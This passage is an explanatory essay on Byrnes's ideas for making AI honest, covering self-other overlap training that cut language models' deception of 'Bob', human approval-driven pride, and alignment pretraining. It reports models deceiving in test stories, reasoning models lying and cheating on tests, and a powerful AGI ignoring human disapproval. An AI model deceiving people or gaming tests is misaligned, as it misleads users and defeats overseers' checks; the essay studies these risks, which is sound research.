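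The training used pairs of prompts. In one, the model has the goal of stealing the object and must suggest a room to itself, while in the other, Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to him. The researchers recorded the model's activity at one layer for each prompt, and trained the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two recordings. The idea is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so it should stop misleading Bob if it processes his case like its own. They trained each of three models five times and tested every version on 250 examples. They also used two other stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room, to test whether the effect would carry over. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training.

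| | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Burglar** | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 2.7 |
| **Treasure hunt** | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| **Escape room** | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |

Simply asking the models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference. The training had little effect on their general ability. On a standard conversation test, Mistral's score stayed about the same, and the other two lost less than half a point out of ten. The models could also still tell themselves from Bob. When asked where Bob thought an object was, Mistral and Gemma were always right, and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time.

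These are large effects, but it isn't clear that overlap caused them. A model that had only learned to name the room with the expensive object would also look honest in the burglar story, and the training prompts are very close to that story. Mistral improved a great deal on the burglar story but hardly at all on the treasure hunt. In Gemma, deception fell by 90 percentage points, but the researchers' first measure of overlap did not change on average. They then looked at a different set of layers and found more overlap there. The starting point can also vary. In a workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Mistral deceived Bob 95.2% of the time before training, not 73.6%.

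The researchers also tried the method on agents that learn from reward, which are closer to Byrnes's machine. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent that didn't know followed the blue one. One version of the blue agent earned reward for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues report that agents trained for overlap were significantly less deceptive. But each agent was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so the result is weak evidence about a machine with a rich concept of itself.

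The method also pairs the model with the wrong person for the first-person problem. It trains the model to treat Bob, who is deceived, more as it would treat itself. This resembles the empathy that Byrnes considered in 2021 and rejected because it gives an AGI no objection to a deception that leaves its victim happy. To use the video of Alice, engineers would have to increase the AGI's overlap with Alice, who does the deceiving. Even then, more overlap would tend to make the AGI judge her lies and its own alike, whereas Byrnes wants it to be strict about its own lies and indifferent to hers.

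The overlap also might not last in an AGI that keeps learning. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes argues that "me being happy" and "someone else being happy" are not very similar situations to a brain, and that brains can easily learn to feel quite differently about situations that have something in common. An AGI that learns from reward could therefore learn to separate its concepts of itself and Bob again whenever it gained something by treating Bob differently from itself. Its programmers couldn't simply forbid this, because to tell Bob anything useful, an AGI has to keep track of what it knows and he doesn't.

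## Do humans and language models already turn examples of others into conduct of their own?

People often get from "she does that" to "I want to do that" without anyone editing their self-concept. In his 2021 research agenda, Byrnes noted that a three-year-old who sees a seven-year-old doing something often wants to do exactly the same thing. In his main series, someone notices that everyone in their friend group is wearing green lipstick and comes to want it too. Byrnes therefore thought that human social instincts might contain a solution to the first-person problem. Language models also pick up conduct from text about others, though in a very different way.

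### Why people copy

People are selective about whom they copy. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes points out that you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he adds that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds but ignore 40-year-olds, or make a show of doing the opposite of what they do. Seeing a behaviour isn't enough to explain this difference. Byrnes concludes that people imitate others because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward.

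Byrnes illustrates the alternative with a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer with no social drives learns that Ahmed gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. This observer will join the queue if they already want ice cream, but watching Ahmed doesn't make them want anything new. Most people, by contrast, feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or decide that only losers queue at this hour, and so they also learn something about what they themselves should do. Byrnes thinks the observer without social drives is the natural default, including for a brain-like AGI.

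### How approval could become pride

Genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a particular friend or her approval, because each brain learns its concepts from scratch. An AGI's programmers face the same difficulty, because the concepts in its world-model are unlabelled. Yet evolution has somehow made people care about what their friends feel and think.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a mechanism that starts with crude innate detectors in the brainstem, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. These detectors switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). Learned predictors, which work like Thought Assessors, pick up which concepts tend to accompany the flag, so the thought of an absent friend can later switch it on too.

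While the flag is on, the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body. Suppose I look up and see Zoe, who is stressed. Because my attention is on her and not on my body, any feelings my cortex now represents are probably ones I associate with her. A predictor that learned to detect stress in me therefore responds to hers. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and doesn't require me to imagine the world from her point of view.

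The predictor learns only while I am attending to my own body. If it also learned while I was looking at Zoe, it would often be trained on cases where she was stressed and I wasn't, and it would gradually stop responding to her, just as an AGI might unlearn self-other overlap.

A circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem then turns the other person's apparent feelings into reward. It depends on whether I regard them as a friend or an enemy, and on a brief jump in arousal that tracks how much seems to be at stake. Roughly:

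reward = (friend or enemy, + or −) × (how much is at stake) × (how pleased they seem)

A friend's distress therefore feels bad and an enemy's distress feels good, and my boss's mood affects me more than my neighbour's. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is a friend or idol | The other person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
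| **They aren't thinking about me** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer |
| **They are thinking about me** | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

The same circuit can produce both sympathy and a desire for approval because it responds strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face me or says "hey". At such moments the other person is usually thinking about me, so I learn to want them to be pleased with me as well as pleased in general.

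Sympathy Reward alone wouldn't make anyone honest. Byrnes says it gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. He thinks Approval Reward discourages this and usually outweighs Sympathy Reward.

Approval Reward can make a person want to be honest. Suppose Carol deeply admires Doris, who values honesty. When Carol is honest, Doris comes to associate her with something Doris likes, and Carol finds this rewarding. Even if Doris hasn't noticed, imagining Doris's approval gives Carol a weaker version of the same reward. Byrnes suspects that some people do this as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without realising it, and he thinks the resulting feeling is sometimes what we call pride.

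The habit also affects how people think about themselves. Someone who has the thought "myself lying" pictures themselves as if from outside, so they tend to think of how they would look to others. If the people they admire despise liars, the thought becomes aversive. In the toy calculation, that aversion would supply the missing value for the pairing of "I" with "deceive".

Byrnes's account also suggests how Carol could learn from the video of Alice deceiving Bob. She might learn only what Alice did if she watched it alone. But if she watched it with Doris and saw Doris wince, she would also learn what Doris thinks of liars, and might come to dislike the thought of being one. Doris's reaction would serve as a label, but only because Carol already cares what Doris thinks.

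### Where pride falls short

Pride isn't quite what Byrnes wants from an AGI, because the drive that makes Carol honest also gives her a reason to police other people. She can also earn Doris's approval by getting angry at Ella for lying.

A commenter doubted that Approval Reward could explain how such policing began, since punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes suggested that it starts with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, and Alice may start treating her as an enemy. From many such quarrels, everyone learns that anger at a person usually means disliking what they are doing. Carol can then show that she values honesty by getting angry at Ella for lying. The commenter found this plausible, but Byrnes hasn't worked out how the brain switches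 from treating someone as a friend to treating them as an enemy.

The drive does not favour honesty in particular. People with different idols may take pride in being ruthless or in wearing baggy jeans. The wish for credit and the fear of blame also lead people to sugar-coat bad news, feign ignorance and lie.

Pride might also fail when nobody is watching, as fear of blame does, because it grows out of the same concern for what others think. Byrnes argues that the feeling doesn't disappear so quickly in people. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside can feel anxious even when certain that the spider won't get out. Similarly, someone certain that nobody will find out can still feel bad about breaking a norm. But Byrnes says this feeling may have only a very small influence, and he is confident of it only in the short term.

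### What neuroscience supports

Byrnes is more confident about the beginning of this account than the end. He calls the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid in my mind", and feels "pretty good" about the empathetic simulation. He says the circuit that turns other people's feelings into reward is much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. In May 2026 he posted a third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still a preprint and still subtitled "a sketch".

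An AI researcher who admires the theory reviews the evidence from other laboratories in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. In mice, the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types, as one would expect if evolution had put many specific instincts there. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and circuits that control mating. These findings support the general idea that innate circuits shape social behaviour. They don't show that any circuit detects another animal's feelings in the way Byrnes describes, and the essay's author calls his theory "far from validated in its details".

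The essay's most relevant example is the young songbird, which memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So at least one kind of brain can turn another animal's behaviour into a standard for its own. But the bird hears both songs and can compare them directly, whereas an AGI has no such easy way to compare a lie it is planning with one it has watched Alice tell.

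Rats provide weaker evidence. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, or freed a trapped rat if they felt friendly towards it. He admits that a simpler mechanism could explain this. Perhaps a happy rat squeaks in a certain way, and other rats find the squeak rewarding.

Psychologists have reached a similar view of pride without relying on Byrnes's circuit. Estrada's report for the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) on a 2018 study quotes its lead author, Daniel Sznycer, describing pride as "an internal reward" for acts that make others value us. The UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology adds that pride evolved to make people advertise such acts too. These accounts support the link between pride and approval, but they also suggest that pride is partly about being seen to be good.

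### Could an AGI have these drives?

Byrnes sees humans as evidence that a plan based on social instincts could work in principle, because at least a few people turn out wise and kind. Engineers would write something like the human social drives into the AGI's reward function, whereas the 2023 plan would have them plant a particular desire. This might help the AGI's desires last. On Byrnes's account, a desire fades if reward stops supporting it, but Approval Reward would keep supporting a desire to be honest as long as the AGI admired people who value honesty.

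Engineers could also leave out some of the worst human traits. If they fixed the friend-or-enemy setting so that the AGI always saw people as friends, it would never enjoy anyone's suffering. Byrnes thinks sympathy for victims would be enough to make it stand up to bullies, without any spite. But an AGI that had never felt spite might be bad at simulating a spiteful person's feelings, so he suspects that engineers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

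Byrnes writes in *My AGI safety research* that his biggest concern is that social instincts may have the effects we want only in an agent that runs at human speed, within a human society where no one is too powerful. These conditions might have to hold for as long as the AGI runs, and he fears that this isn't feasible.

His theory suggests some reasons for this concern. Approval Reward is stronger when more seems to be at stake with the other person. An AGI that could easily overpower everyone might feel that very little was at stake with any of us, so our disapproval would hardly bother it. People also avoid disapproval by changing the subject, finding new friends or persuading themselves that others approve, and powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers. Permanently marking everyone as a friend would prevent the AGI from dismissing its critics as enemies, but the AGI could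 still ignore them.

Some people seem to lack Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Byrnes theorizes that many sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which weakens both drives but leaves others, such as hunger, at normal strength. If he is right, engineers could copy the circuit correctly and still build something like a sociopath by setting arousal too low.

When a commenter asked whether an AGI might care as little about our approval as we care about birds' approval, Byrnes replied that nobody could usefully discuss this without a much more detailed plan. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* (2025), he wrote that he hoped he hadn't implied that Approval Reward was "definitely a great plan" for an AGI.

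### Language models copy without wanting to

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". If the next letter in a training passage is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context, and this doesn't require it to admire the writer or want to be like them.

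Brains can't learn to act just by learning to predict what others do. When a person watches someone speak, their brain learns to predict sounds and images, but to speak themselves, they have to send commands to their own mouth. There is no simple way to translate those predictions into commands. *Universal AI as Imitation*, which presents a theory of purposeful behaviour based on learned patterns instead of reward, acknowledges that third-person patterns don't automatically become first-person ones.

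Pretraining therefore avoids much of the first-person problem. A helpful answer that somebody else wrote is also an example of what the model should write, so developers don't need to wait for the model to give a helpful answer first. But the model learns from liars in the same way, so developers still have to select the behaviour they want.

Much of a language model's shift from examples of others to conduct of its own happens after pretraining. But Byrnes argues that, in the models of mid-2025, this later training mostly selected among behaviours that pretraining had already supplied. He gives a partly made-up example of a difficult mathematical proof. A model with random settings might produce it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. In these figures, pretraining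 multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷, and all the later training multiplies it by 300.

Byrnes thinks this is why nice behaviour from language models has mostly been sincere. In human writing, people who act kindly are usually not waiting for a chance to betray someone, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either. Training on human feedback then removes a lot of rude and incoherent behaviour. But real niceness looks the same as niceness that will end when an opportunity arises, so this training can't separate the two and leaves their ratio roughly unchanged.

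Byrnes worries more about reinforcement learning on checkable problems, because it rewards success however the model achieves it. He expects this to make ruthless behaviour more common, and cites reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. Developers can reduce the damage by fixing tests that a model could pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. He says people should worry more about deception and scheming if this kind of training comes to dominate.

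### Models that become what they read about

Imitation explains how a model could learn honesty from honest writing, but it doesn't so easily explain what happens when a model reads *about* an honest AI. The sentence "This AI never deceives its users" describes someone else's conduct, like the label on a video, and a model that merely imitated it would write more sentences like it.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but showed them no examples of its answers. When asked to answer questions as Pangolin, the models sometimes answered in German, but only if the training data described each chatbot in many different wordings. Larger models did better.

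The result shows that a model can turn a description into behaviour. But the researchers' prompts supplied the chatbot's name, so the model didn't have to infer that the description applied to it. Answering in German when asked to be Pangolin is also closer to playing a part than to having a desire.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied conduct that matters more for safety. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AIs made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

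This is good evidence that third-person text can change a model's own conduct, and the change was large. Developers can also write documents about well-behaved AIs without waiting for a model to misbehave. However, a low misalignment score doesn't show why a model behaves well. It might be averse to deceiving people itself, it might dislike deception by anyone, or it might have learned that AIs in its training text behave well and be continuing the pattern. To tell the first two apart, researchers would have to see what a model does about other people's lies when it can stop them.

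The experiment also doesn't show what would happen under much heavier reinforcement learning. The effects survived the later training that Tice and colleagues used, but they were weaker after it. If deception reliably earned more reward, a habit learned from reading about honest AIs might not last.

The method would be even less useful for a brain-like AGI, which by Byrnes's definition doesn't turn text directly into behaviour. Such an AGI could read the same documents and learn that people expect AIs to be honest, much as the observer without social drives learns from Ahmed where to get ice cream. But it would be honest only if that helped it get something it already wanted.
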